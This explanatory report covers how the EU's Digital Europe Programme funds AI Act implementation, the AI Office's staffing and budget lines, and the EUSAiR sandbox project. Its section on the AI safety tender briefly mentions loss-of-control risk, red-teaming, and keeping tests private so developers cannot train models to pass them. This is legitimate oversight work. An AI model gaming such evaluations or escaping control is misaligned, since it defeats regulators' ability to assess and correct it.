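# How the EU's Digital Europe Programme pays for AI Act implementation and the AI Office

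## The programme, the AI Act and the route from budget to project

The Digital Europe Programme is the European Union's fund for putting digital technology to use. The EU set it up in 2021 through Regulation (EU) 2021/694, with a budget of EUR 7.588 billion for 2021 to 2027. In 2023 the Chips Act, a law to strengthen Europe's semiconductor industry, raised that budget to just over EUR 8.16 billion and added semiconductors as the programme's sixth "specific objective". The other five are high-performance computing, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and trust, advanced digital skills, and the deployment and interoperability of digital services.

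The Digital Europe Programme counts as a deployment programme because it pays for technology that already works in the laboratory and helps hospitals, firms and public bodies buy it, install it or test it in real conditions. Research belongs mainly to Horizon Europe, a separate and much larger fund. The European Commission's current spending plan, the *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026), shows the rough boundary between research and deployment. AI products that enter one of the programme's new testing sites should be between levels six and eight on the EU's nine-level scale of technological readiness, where level one is basic research and level nine is a system proven in everyday operation.

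The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, obliges the Commission and the 27 member states to supervise the AI market. This work needs staff, test methods and guidance more than it needs supercomputers.

### The tasks in the AI Act and who carries them

The AI Act regulates AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices or critical infrastructure. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many different tasks and that other firms build into their products. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the opening article lists market surveillance and enforcement as well as support for innovation, with a particular focus on smaller firms, and all of this work costs public money.

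The AI Office, part of the Commission's digital department, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities check most AI systems and can order a product off the market. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

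Member states must also set up AI regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a developer builds and tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The Commission may offer member states technical support, advice and tools for this. To help small firms, the Commission must provide a single information platform and a simplified form for technical documentation, and national authorities may give their own guidance. The Commission must also designate at least one Union AI testing support structure, a laboratory that works only for public authorities. It keeps the EU database in which providers register high-risk systems.

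The Commission requests standards, and CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation bodies outside government, write them. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Where no such standard exists, firms have to work out for themselves how to comply.

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and the national authorities were late. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of those rules would have started to apply. The Act's dates are now as follows.

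| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
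| 2 August 2027 | Each member state has a sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as biometrics (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, listed in Annex I (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply, even for older systems |

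The first high-risk requirements begin in December 2027, the last month of both Digital Europe and the EU's seven-year budget, and the requirements for products begin after that. Digital Europe can therefore pay for preparation, but the next budget will have to pay for most of the supervision of high-risk systems.

### How money reaches a project

The multiannual financial framework, the EU's seven-year plan, caps what each programme can spend. Within that cap, the Parliament and the Council agree a budget each year, with separate lines for the Digital Europe Programme's objectives. Before the Commission can sign any funding agreements, it has to adopt a work programme, after consulting the member states. This decision lists the actions for the next two or three years and gives each one an indicative budget and a type of funding.

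The next step depends on who will do the work. For a grant, the Commission publishes a call for proposals, and outside organisations apply with their own projects. For procurement, it publishes a call for tenders or uses an existing framework contract to buy a service it has specified. It can also entrust the money to another body, such as the European Space Agency or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the 2025–2027 plan, the Commission set aside about EUR 703 million for grants, EUR 356 million for procurement and EUR 252 million for other bodies to manage.

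Officials first check that a grant proposal is complete and on time, and that the applicants are eligible and have the means to do the work. Independent experts then help to score it on relevance, implementation and impact. Proposals that reach the threshold are ranked, and the Commission chooses among them based on their scores, the programme's priorities and the money available. The Commission and the successful applicants then sign a grant agreement. The current timetable allows about nine months from the opening of a call to signature.

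The share of eligible costs that the EU covers depends on the type of grant. A simple grant covers 50%, and the participants or their governments pay the other half. Grants for procurement, in which the recipients spend most of the money on buying goods and services, also cover 50%. A grant to support small and medium-sized firms covers 75% of those firms' costs and 50% of everyone else's. Coordination and support actions, which the Commission describes as small grants, cover 100% of the costs of networking, guidance, training, studies and help with standardisation. Under a procurement contract, the Commission is the customer and pays the agreed price.

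These rates suit infrastructure better than regulation. A company that pays half the cost of a test site can hope to earn some of it back. Guidance for regulators brings in no revenue, so an organisation that writes it has little reason to join a project that covers only 50% of its costs. Full funding solves that problem, but within this programme it usually comes in small amounts.

### The AI Act call of 2024

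The programme's dedicated call for AI Act work illustrates the route from work programme to signed grant. On 14 December 2023, less than a week after negotiators reached a political deal on the Act, the Commission amended its 2023–2024 work programme by Implementing Decision C(2023) 8620. EU Grants' *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), the call document of 15 February 2024, sets out the terms of the call that followed, DIGITAL-2024-AI-ACT-06. Applications opened on 29 February and closed on 29 May. The Commission planned to evaluate them in June and July, inform applicants by August and sign the grants in February 2025, about a year after applications opened.

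The EU thus offered the money before the law was in force, and applicants had to plan around a text that was not yet final. The call document, for example, cites "Article 68a" for the testing structures, a number the published Act does not use. Starting early still made sense, because the Commission wanted common sandbox guidelines within ten months of the project's start and member states at the time expected a 2026 deadline.

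| Topic | Purpose | EU money | Type of grant and rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Innovation Accelerator | Guidance, compliance tools and a single online platform | EUR 6 million | Grant for procurement, 50% |
| AI regulatory sandboxes | Coordination and common tools for national authorities | EUR 2 million | Coordination and support action, 100% |
| Union testing facilities | Pilot for the future testing structures, with input to standards | EUR 1.5 million | Coordination and support action, 100% |

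The three topics together had EUR 9.5 million, just over 0.1% of the programme's seven-year budget. The accelerator would have needed another EUR 6 million from its participants, bringing the total for work under the call to EUR 15.5 million. Its finished tools had to be public and open to any provider or user of AI, so the participants could not count on sales to cover their half of the cost.

The EU Grants document also tied the projects to one another. The accelerator would draft tools, the sandbox project would try them out with AI developers, and the results would go on the accelerator's platform. The sandbox project therefore depended on a second grant, which was uncertain because the Commission kept the right to withhold or redistribute the money. The sandbox grant went to EUSAiR, a project that helps national authorities set up and coordinate their sandboxes.

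Two of the programme's usual award criteria did not apply to any of the three topics: whether a project strengthens the EU's digital supply chain and whether it overcomes a lack of market finance. These criteria suit a data centre better than a training course for inspectors. The general rules allow such exemptions, so the Commission could fit regulatory work into the programme without changing its legal basis.

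A security restriction did apply to all three, under Article 12(6) of the programme's regulation. Applicants had to be legal entities in the EU, in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, or in another country associated with the programme that had passed a security assessment. An entity controlled by owners elsewhere, such as the European subsidiary of an American technology company, could join only if it gave guarantees that protected the security interests of the EU and its member states. The Commission reasoned that the projects would support high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure or by police forces, and that a foreign government might compel a participant to disclose sensitive information. The rule is milder than Article 12(5), which governs the programme's cybersecurity topics and allows the Commission to exclude foreign-controlled entities altogether.

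### The 2025–2027 work programme

The current plan is the last under the present seven-year budget. It covers EUR 3,206.9 million, but well over half goes to three bodies with their own work programmes. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers, receives EUR 820.2 million, the Chips Joint Undertaking EUR 713.6 million and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre EUR 367.2 million. The remaining EUR 1,305.9 million stays in the main work programme, and about half of that, EUR 672.3 million, falls under a chapter called "AI Continent". The chapter's largest item, at EUR 272.2 million, is the network of European Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres that help firms and public bodies adopt digital technology.

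The Commission has amended the plan twice. The first amendment, the European Commission's *Amendment of the Digital Europe Programme and work programme 2025-2027* (2025), is an implementing decision of 6 October 2025 that changes the original financing decision, C(2025) 1839. It reduced the budgets of several actions and cancelled two work strands to free money for "emerging digital priorities". The introduction to the amended plan doesn't give the amounts or name the strands, but alongside these changes it mentions the AI Continent action plan, whose projects include AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training AI models. According to a footnote elsewhere, the Commission proposed in July 2025 to channel money for the gigafactories through EuroHPC.

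The second amendment dates from 19 March 2026. The consolidated text, which the European Commission marks as unofficial, merges it with the first and does not list the changes, but some can be inferred. One topic, worth EUR 6 million, funds tools for detecting information manipulation and implements the European Democracy Shield. The Commission announced that policy in November 2025, so at least the topic's present wording must come from the second amendment. The testing topic probably changed too, because its heading now refers to the Apply AI Strategy, the EU's plan for spreading AI through industry and government, while the summary tables still carry an older title about generative AI. The figures in the merged text are also slightly inconsistent, with programme support given as EUR 22.2 million in one place and EUR 22.7 million in another.

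The plan lists enforcement of the AI Act among its objectives, under the Apply AI Strategy. Chapter 2.3, which implements that strategy with EUR 87.3 million, has no topic devoted to enforcement. Its topics cover sectoral testing sites, generative AI in public administration, virtual worlds, medical imaging, AI-based screening and computer models of the human body. The Act appears mostly as a requirement that public bodies buying generative AI under the programme choose systems that comply with it. The topic on testing sites comes closest to implementing the Act. Its EUR 16 million will pay for facilities that cooperate with national sandboxes and, as far as possible, lend them equipment.

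The other chapters have no topic named after the AI Act either, although the table of contents lists a reporting platform under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The explicit funding for the AI Act is in section 6.3, "Other support actions", which has EUR 18.6 million for three years, or 1.4% of the main work programme. Its indicative list includes studies in support of the AI Office, independent experts on AI policy and "early implementation measures of the AI Act". The same budget also has to cover the evaluation of proposals, communication, work on the Digital Markets Act and a legal helpdesk for the Data Act. The Commission gives no breakdown, so the AI Act's share is unknown.

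The programme's support for the AI Act continues after 2024. The Commission planned to sign the grants from the earlier call in February 2025, so most of that work falls within the current period, and the new plan directs several of its own projects to cooperate with it. The list in section 6.3 also does not include salaries, although staff are the AI Office's most basic need.

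## Paying for the AI Office out of a programme budget

The Digital Europe Programme pays salaries from a separate part of its budget, and the Commission uses this money to staff much of the AI Office. The Commission can do this because the EU budget treats permanent officials and contract staff differently.

The Commission pays its officials from Heading 7 of the seven-year budget, "administrative expenditure". Officials hold posts in the establishment plan, a list that the Parliament and the Council approve with each annual budget, so the Commission needs their approval to add posts, even when it has a new law to enforce. Two other groups of staff do not take up posts in that plan: contract agents, who work for the Commission on fixed or limited contracts, and seconded national experts, whom public bodies in the member states lend to it. The Commission can pay for both groups from a spending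 programme.

Two Digital Europe budget lines matter for the AI Office. Line 02 01 30 01, "support expenditure", covers contract agents, seconded experts and other administrative costs. Line 02 04 03 funds the programme's AI objective and can pay for studies, software and technical contracts. Both lines share the same capped total, so spending more on contract agents leaves less for testing sites or data projects.

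### The decision of January 2024 and the questions from member states

The Commission chose this arrangement before the AI Act was law. It set up the AI Office on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political deal on the Act, so that preparations could start at once. The office works under the annual management plan of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department.

Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) sets out how the office would be financed. Officials would come from DG CONNECT's staff, including people moved from other work. The Commission would pay for external staff by redeploying money within Digital Europe's administrative support, and for operations from the programme's AI objective. The article contains no amounts, so a member state could see which budgets would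 have to cover the office but not how much it would take from each.

Diplomats raised this within days. *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, Euronews, 1 February 2024) draws on the minutes of a meeting between them and the Commission. The office would need about 100 people, and the Commission planned to recruit 80 from elsewhere and transfer 20 internally. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the money would be redistributed and wanted reassurance that the office would have enough staff. The Commission answered that it was not counting on extra money in the seven-year budget. France was concerned about the timetable because negotiators had not yet finished the text of the Act.

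The countries' two requests were hard to satisfy together because, under a fixed ceiling, spending more on the office's staff means spending less on something else in Digital Europe. In 2025 the Commission budgeted about EUR 101,000 a year for each additional external staff member. If all 80 recruits had been on such terms, they would have cost roughly EUR 8 million a year, nearly as much as the whole AI Act call of 2024. That is a tiny part of the programme's budget, but it is large compared with the programme's other spending on the Act.

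### Posts and euros in the Digital Omnibus proposal

The European Commission gave more precise figures in November 2025, when it proposed moving the supervision of many AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), COM(2025) 836. In the proposal's financial statement, which estimates its costs, the Commission estimated that it needed 53 full-time posts for the new supervision and for an EU-level sandbox, which it expected to open in 2028.

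| Source of the money | What it pays for | 2026 (EUR million) | 2027 (EUR million) | Total (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe support, line 02 01 30 01 | 48 external staff and related costs | 2.642 | 6.283 | 8.925 |
| Digital Europe AI objective, line 02 04 03 | Operations | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Heading 7, administrative budget | 5 officials and related costs | 0.965 | 0.965 | 1.930 |
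| Total | | 4.107 | 7.748 | 11.855 |

Digital Europe would thus carry 84% of the cost. The 2026 figure for external staff is low because it covers only six months.

All of this money was to come from funds already planned for Digital Europe. For 2026 the Commission planned to cover the staff costs from the programme's administrative budget. For 2027 it planned to take them from line 02 04 03, which would leave EUR 6.3 million less for AI projects. It still had to request that transfer in the 2027 budget procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council have a say. The EUR 0.5 million a year for operations was already earmarked for the AI Office in Digital Europe's work programme.

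The Commission justified using Digital Europe by arguing that the proposal served one of the programme's main aims, faster development and deployment of AI in Europe. This argument is convincing for the sandbox, where companies would test new systems before launch, but less so for the other tasks, which include examining source code, handling complaints and imposing penalties. A single supervisor may well make it simpler to launch a product across the EU, as the Commission argued, but the same staff would also have to act against products that break the rules.

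The Commission expected to fill 15 of the 53 posts with people it already employed: five officials and ten external staff, including three contract agents for the sandbox and two people to manage IT tools. The other 38 posts were additional, and all were charged to Digital Europe's support line. In a footnote, the Commission describes all 48 external posts as additional, which does not fit the rest of its statement. The 48 appear to be the 38 additional posts plus the ten external staff who would change jobs within the office.

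### From 100 staff to more than 140

The AI Office has outgrown the original plan. On an undated web page, the European Commission says the office has more than 125 staff in six units, with two advisers. In 2026, before the office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament in a reply that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

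These totals overstate the number of people who enforce the Act. Four of the six units deal with robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. The other two, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", do most of the regulatory work. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a Cypriot news report, they together had 71 people when the enforcement powers took effect, which is about half of the office.

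The Commission wants to enlarge both units. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026), a call that closed on 8 September 2026, sought technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals for about 40 contract posts during 2027. If nobody left, the two units would grow by more than half, to about 111 people. But the posts depend on the 2027 budget and the financial framework for 2028–2034, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment.

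These 40 posts probably overlap with the 38 in the Omnibus proposal, so adding the two numbers would be a mistake. Both concern enforcement by the AI Office and rely on external staff. However, the Omnibus estimate included five seconded national experts and assumed a mid-2026 start, while the call is for contract agents only, in 2027. If these are largely the same posts, hiring has slipped by at least half a year, and the AI Office took on its wider duties without most of the people it had asked for.

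The advertised contracts last one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. Someone who joins in early 2027 would have to leave or find another kind of post by early 2033. With programme money, the Commission can hire without waiting for new permanent posts, but the time limit leads to turnover in an office whose staff need to know a handful of large AI companies well.

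### Is the office understaffed?

Politis reported that policymakers and AI experts had raised concerns about whether the AI Office had enough staff for its growing duties. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, submitted the parliamentary question after revelations about Mythos, an advanced model from the American company Anthropic. He asked how many officials worked on such models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them.

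Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, answered that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that the cybersecurity agency ENISA supported the Commission's digital department. From August 2026, companies would have to answer the AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models.

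This is a reasonable reply about skills and legal powers, but it does not show that about 40 people are enough. The Commission had already conceded part of the critics' case on numbers when it wrote in the Omnibus financial statement that the AI Office's staff were fully occupied with existing tasks and were enough only for the existing scope of supervision. For comparison, Kroet notes that in early 2024 the Commission was building a team of over 100 full-time staff to enforce its two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

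National authorities have a similar problem. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, told a conference that "most member states are almost broke" and that they were losing technical experts to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission cited the shortage of specialists in arguing for the Omnibus, saying that national authorities would need fewer experts if the AI Office supervised more systems. Centralising supervision may make better use of scarce experts, but it also moves part of the cost from national budgets to Digital Europe.

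### Buying expertise

The AI Office also buys outside technical help. Its main tender for such help, "Technical assistance for AI safety", was worth EUR 9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender on 2 May 2025, three months before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. Bidders had until 25 August to submit offers.

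The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), cites three articles of the Act that allow the Commission to monitor compliance, evaluate general-purpose models, and require a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The contractors supply tests and evidence for this work, but the Commission keeps the power to act on them.

The Commission split the tender into six lots. Five concern particular risks from general-purpose models:

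- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, meaning help with making or using such weapons
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation of people
- sociotechnical risks, a broad category for harms to society

The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging AI safety groups to bid, values the lots on CBRN and loss of control at EUR 1.8 million each, cyber offence at EUR 2 million and manipulation at EUR 1.2 million. That leaves about EUR 2.3 million for the other two lots.

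For each of the five risks, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to determine how a model could cause harm and what level of risk is too high. They then build tests that only the Commission can see, which makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass them. They also fit existing public tests into the same framework, write a standard procedure for assessing risks, and brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. On request, they do more demanding work such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful.

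FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the CBRN work with SecureBio and SaferAI, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its subcontractors include GovAI, a research group that will work on threat models. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming in the lot on manipulation. The AI Office chose Technopolis Group for the sociotechnical lot. This consultancy had helped the Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose models. Its partners include TNO, Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis's work began in January 2026, seven months before the AI Office could enforce the rules on models, and runs to the end of 2028.

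BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), a post by a company that audits AI systems, names Digital Europe as the source of the money. This fits Article 8 of the 2024 decision, which funds the office's operations from the AI objective, budget line 02 04 03. The tender is worth EUR 9 million over three years, or about EUR 3 million a year, roughly the cost of 30 contract agents. It gives the Commission access to specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks whom it might struggle to hire, but the Commission still needs enough of its own staff to judge their work and defend the results against a company's lawyers.

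The contracts can outlast the programme because line 02 04 03 separates commitments from payments, which lets the Commission sign a contract in one year and pay for the work in later years. The support line, by contrast, needs new money for salaries every year.

The office's demand for outside help is likely to grow. In an action plan on AI and cybersecurity, the European Commission (2026) promised to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate the most advanced AI models, known as frontier AI, before companies release them. The Commission also buys simpler services. Its *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* (2025) is a call for tenders to supply chatbots that support the implementation of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

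### The interim evaluation

The European Commission published its interim evaluation of Digital Europe, *The Digital Europe Programme* (COM(2025) 771), on 18 December 2025, almost two years after the dispute with member states. The evaluation draws on a mid-2024 survey of grant recipients, a survey of people who used the services, stakeholder consultations and evaluations by other bodies. Much of the evidence is self-reported. For example, 58% of grant recipients said they had improved their institutional reputation, and 38% said they had launched innovative products or services.

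These methods reveal little about the AI Act, because the survey of grant recipients came before the first dedicated grants. The evaluation lists what the programme funds for the Act (the AI innovation accelerator, sandboxes, testing facilities and the database of high-risk systems), but does not measure whether companies or authorities found it easier to apply the law.

In the evaluation, the Commission found that Digital Europe had absorbed three of the major budget shifts of the period. The first two were the new objective for semiconductors and then the emergency mechanism under the Cyber Solidarity Act, a law on responding to large cyberattacks. The most recent was the AI factories, which give companies access to supercomputers for AI, along with the planned gigafactories. The Commission treats these changes as proof that the programme is flexible and strategically important.

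The AI Office is missing from both the three re-orientations and the list of support for the AI Act, although the 2024 decision charged its external staff and operations to the programme. Denmark, Finland and Sweden had asked where the money would come from, but the evaluation does not identify which projects received less. The semiconductor example is also a poor comparison, because the Chips Act came with a larger budget for the programme, whereas the AI Office had to be funded within the existing total.

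The sums are nevertheless small. The EUR 9.9 million that the Omnibus proposal would charge to Digital Europe in 2026 and 2027 is about 0.12% of the programme's seven-year budget. Even with the earlier staff and the safety tender, the AI Office has probably taken little money from any supercomputer or cybersecurity project. The countries' other worry, that the office might not have enough staff, has proved more serious. Digital Europe's flexibility let the Commission pay for a modest office quickly, but each expansion still depends on finding money that the Commission had meant to spend on something else.

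The evaluation also found that public administrations, universities and smaller firms often struggled to find their half of the costs of grant-funded projects, and that many member states have no organised scheme to help. This affects regulatory work, but the AI Office avoids the problem because the Commission pays its staff and contractors directly.

### After 2027

On 16 July 2025, the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for the years after 2027. One of its four policy areas, "Digital Leadership", would support digital technology from research to large-scale deployment. The Commission wants the fund to have a single set of rules, more freedom to respond to new priorities, and loans and equity investments that attract private money. The fund's grants would also be easier to combine with money from other EU programmes.

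Most of these changes would help companies and research groups. Loans and equity are no use to a regulator, and the interim evaluation's section on the fund does not mention the AI Office. With greater flexibility, the Commission could move money towards supervision more quickly, but it could also move money away. The AI Office mainly needs a support line like the present one, from which the Commission can pay contract staff. The Omnibus estimate assumes that programme money will still be available after 2027 and includes EUR 7.3 million for that period, apparently as a yearly cost.

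The timing is awkward for prospective staff. A contract agent who starts in mid-2027 will come up for renewal in mid-2028, about half a year after the first high-risk requirements begin to apply. The agent's salary will then have to come from a seven-year budget that the EU had not yet agreed when the Commission advertised the job.

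## Coordinating the national sandboxes: the EUSAiR project

Member states have to staff and fund their own AI regulatory sandboxes. The Digital Europe Programme pays for EUSAiR, a smaller project that writes common guidelines, trains officials and tests sandbox procedures with companies.

Regulatory sandboxes come from finance. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products under its supervision, with temporary relief from some rules. By the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted such schemes, according to *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) cites studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and attracted venture capital to financial technology. But he also cites a World Bank warning that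 paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh these benefits. Unlike other sandboxes, the EU's AI sandboxes are compulsory for every member state, according to *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes ecosystem*.

### The duty and the new deadline

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a member state can set up its required sandbox alone or with other states, or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage. This helps small countries, which may have few applicants and specialists.

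In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. They also allowed, but did not require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems that it alone supervises, with priority for smaller companies. The adopted article doesn't include the Commission's planned 2028 start.

Article 58 requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act that sets detailed, binding rules for how all these sandboxes work. The Omnibus widened the scope of those rules to include governance, such as the role of data protection authorities.

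### A developer's route through a sandbox

Suppose a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act. The start-up applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox. The authority must use transparent and fair selection criteria and decide within three months. Small firms pay nothing for the core services.

The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan with a time limit and safeguards. If the start-up wants to test the software on real applicants, the same plan must cover those tests.

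During testing, the authority looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, checks whether the start-up's remedies work, and explains how to meet the Act's requirements. If it finds a significant risk that the start-up cannot effectively reduce, it can suspend the tests or remove the start-up from the sandbox. The data protection authority also takes part because the software processes personal data.

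At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the tests and their results. The report isn't a certificate, but market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the independent organisations that assess products) must take it "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

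The authorities also cannot fine the start-up for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws if the authority responsible for them helped to supervise the system and gave guidance, so the start-up benefits from involving the data protection authority. It remains liable for any damage its tests cause to other people.

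The new dates leave companies little time to prepare for the high-risk requirements in a sandbox. If a sandbox opens on 2 August 2027 and its authority takes the full three months to admit a company, the company will have only one month before the first of those requirements apply. It can still use the sandbox after that.

### What the Commission asked for

The sandbox topic in the 2024 call was meant to prevent 27 authorities from each inventing their own procedures. According to EU Grants, the winning project would develop common guidelines and tools for every step from setting up a sandbox to supervising it, ideally within ten months. It would also organise tests of this material with AI developers, with national authorities supervising, ideally within 16 months.

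Throughout, the project would offer those authorities training, technical and legal support, and channels for exchanging information. By the end, it would analyse the experience gained in the sandboxes and make recommendations to policymakers. The Commission also wanted the guidelines to leave member states some flexibility but be uniform enough for every country to recognise participation in another country's sandbox. These aims are in tension, and because the project has no legal powers, it can only persuade authorities to use the same procedures.

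### EUSAiR and its supercomputing centres

EUSAiR, short for "EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI", won the grant (number 101195535). *EUSAiR*, a page by project partner Cineca, gives the project's dates as 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2026. The guidelines were therefore due by the end of September 2025 and the tests by the end of March 2026.

The *Consortium* page on EUSAiR's website lists nine partners and three affiliated organisations. Four of the twelve are supercomputing centres. ICSC, Italy's national centre for high-performance computing, manages the project and coordinates the pilots. Cineca leads the Italian pilot, and Finland's CSC leads another. There are three pilots in total, according to CSC's *EUSAiR*. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center designs the operating procedures.

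The other members include ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that is writing the legal framework, and TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents small technology firms, and the University of Bologna leads the training. The only public authority is ACN, Italy's cybersecurity agency, which expected to become one of the country's supervisors under the AI Act. AESIA, the Spanish authority with the most practical experience of an AI Act sandbox, is not listed as a member.

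Even if EUSAiR received the topic's full EUR 2 million, its twelve organisations would each get about EUR 83,000 a year on average, less than the Commission budgets for one additional external employee at the AI Office. Divided among the 27 member states, the money would come to about EUR 74,000 per country over two years. That amount can pay for templates and courses, but not for the specialists who run a sandbox.

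Supercomputers are a surprising choice for a project about regulation. Cineca argues that authorities need places to test AI that are independent of the developers, and that using several large public facilities makes it possible to compare the results. This makes sense for large models or simulations, which a regulator would otherwise have to test on the company's own equipment. Supercomputers matter much less to a firm that only needs to know whether its product counts as high-risk. The choice also suits the funding programme, which already invests heavily in supercomputers.

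### Pilots and a sandbox "à la carte"

According to its *Action Plan*, EUSAiR divides its work on sandbox design into two parts. The Union Sandbox Framework covers governance, legal and ethical rules, and the criteria for entering and leaving a sandbox. The Operational Sandbox Scheme turns these into workflows, monitoring and compliance procedures that an authority can use day to day.

To join an EUSAiR pilot, according to the European Commission's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, a developer submits a short proposal describing its system and its regulatory problem, then discusses them with the project team in a one-hour meeting. It can ask for advice or for "digital sandboxing", meaning tests in a computing environment. Participation is free, and EUSAiR claims no rights to the technology. National authorities can also join to improve their own procedures. The consortium is not a competent authority,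 so a place in a pilot does not by itself give a developer the Act's protection from fines.

The choice between advice and testing reflects EUSAiR's idea of "regulatory sandboxes à la carte", in which developers take only the services they need. EUSAiR distinguishes AI regulatory sandboxes (AIRS) that offer regulatory guidance, which it calls "AIRS 1.0", from those that add technical testing, "AIRS 2.0". In a preliminary assessment in 2025, it also examined how the EU's other AI initiatives could contribute. Digital innovation hubs could guide small firms towards a sandbox, testing and experimentation facilities could supply real-world sites, and AI factories could provide computing power.

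Research on sandbox governance by Claudio Novelli and co-authors supports this flexibility. As Marcelin summarises it, they divide a sandbox into the periods before, during and after testing, and argue that each participant should get a tailored track on admission because a system in early development needs different help from one that is nearly finished. They also want authorities to plan the exit as carefully as the tests, with a simpler conformity assessment for companies that complete the sandbox.

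### Turning legal requirements into tests

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify which test an inspector should run. Buscemi and colleagues in Luxembourg propose software called the Sandbox Configurator to help with this. They build on EUSAiR's à la carte idea, but their funding came from two other Digital Europe projects: CitCom.ai, a testing facility for smart cities, and the Luxembourg AI Factory.

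They separate controls from tests. Controls are a company's own safeguards, such as procedures for managing risk, and the authority inspects them. Tests measure how the system behaves, and technical experts usually carry them out. The path from the law to a test result has six steps:

1. The developer and the experts decide which properties to examine, based on the system's purpose, its risks and the law.
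2. The experts match each property to a type of test.
3. They link each type of test to standards, scientific literature or good practice, and choose a concrete method.
4. They set up a testing environment with the necessary data and tools.
5. They run the tests and record every step.
6. They write up the results and review them with the authority.

Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented company whose cameras detect dangerous behaviour at road junctions. The cameras have to work when the input varies, treat people without discrimination and produce clear outputs. The experts translate these requirements into robustness tests, a fairness audit and a transparency analysis. They then choose benchmark datasets, software and metrics for each.

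Once the experts have made these choices, the Configurator records the plan in a machine-readable file and checks it for consistency. It then finds suitable tools in a shared catalogue and assembles them into a working environment with a log that reveals any tampering. In the example, the company runs three rounds of tests on its own computers over six months and then a large simulation on a public supercomputer. The results go into the exit report. If the system changes, the company can revise the file and repeat the tests, and the authority can compare the versions.

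Another country could reuse the same file, which would make results easier to compare across borders. But Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to test and how good a result has to be still takes expert judgement. When they wrote, no harmonised standards or official technical guidelines were available to help.

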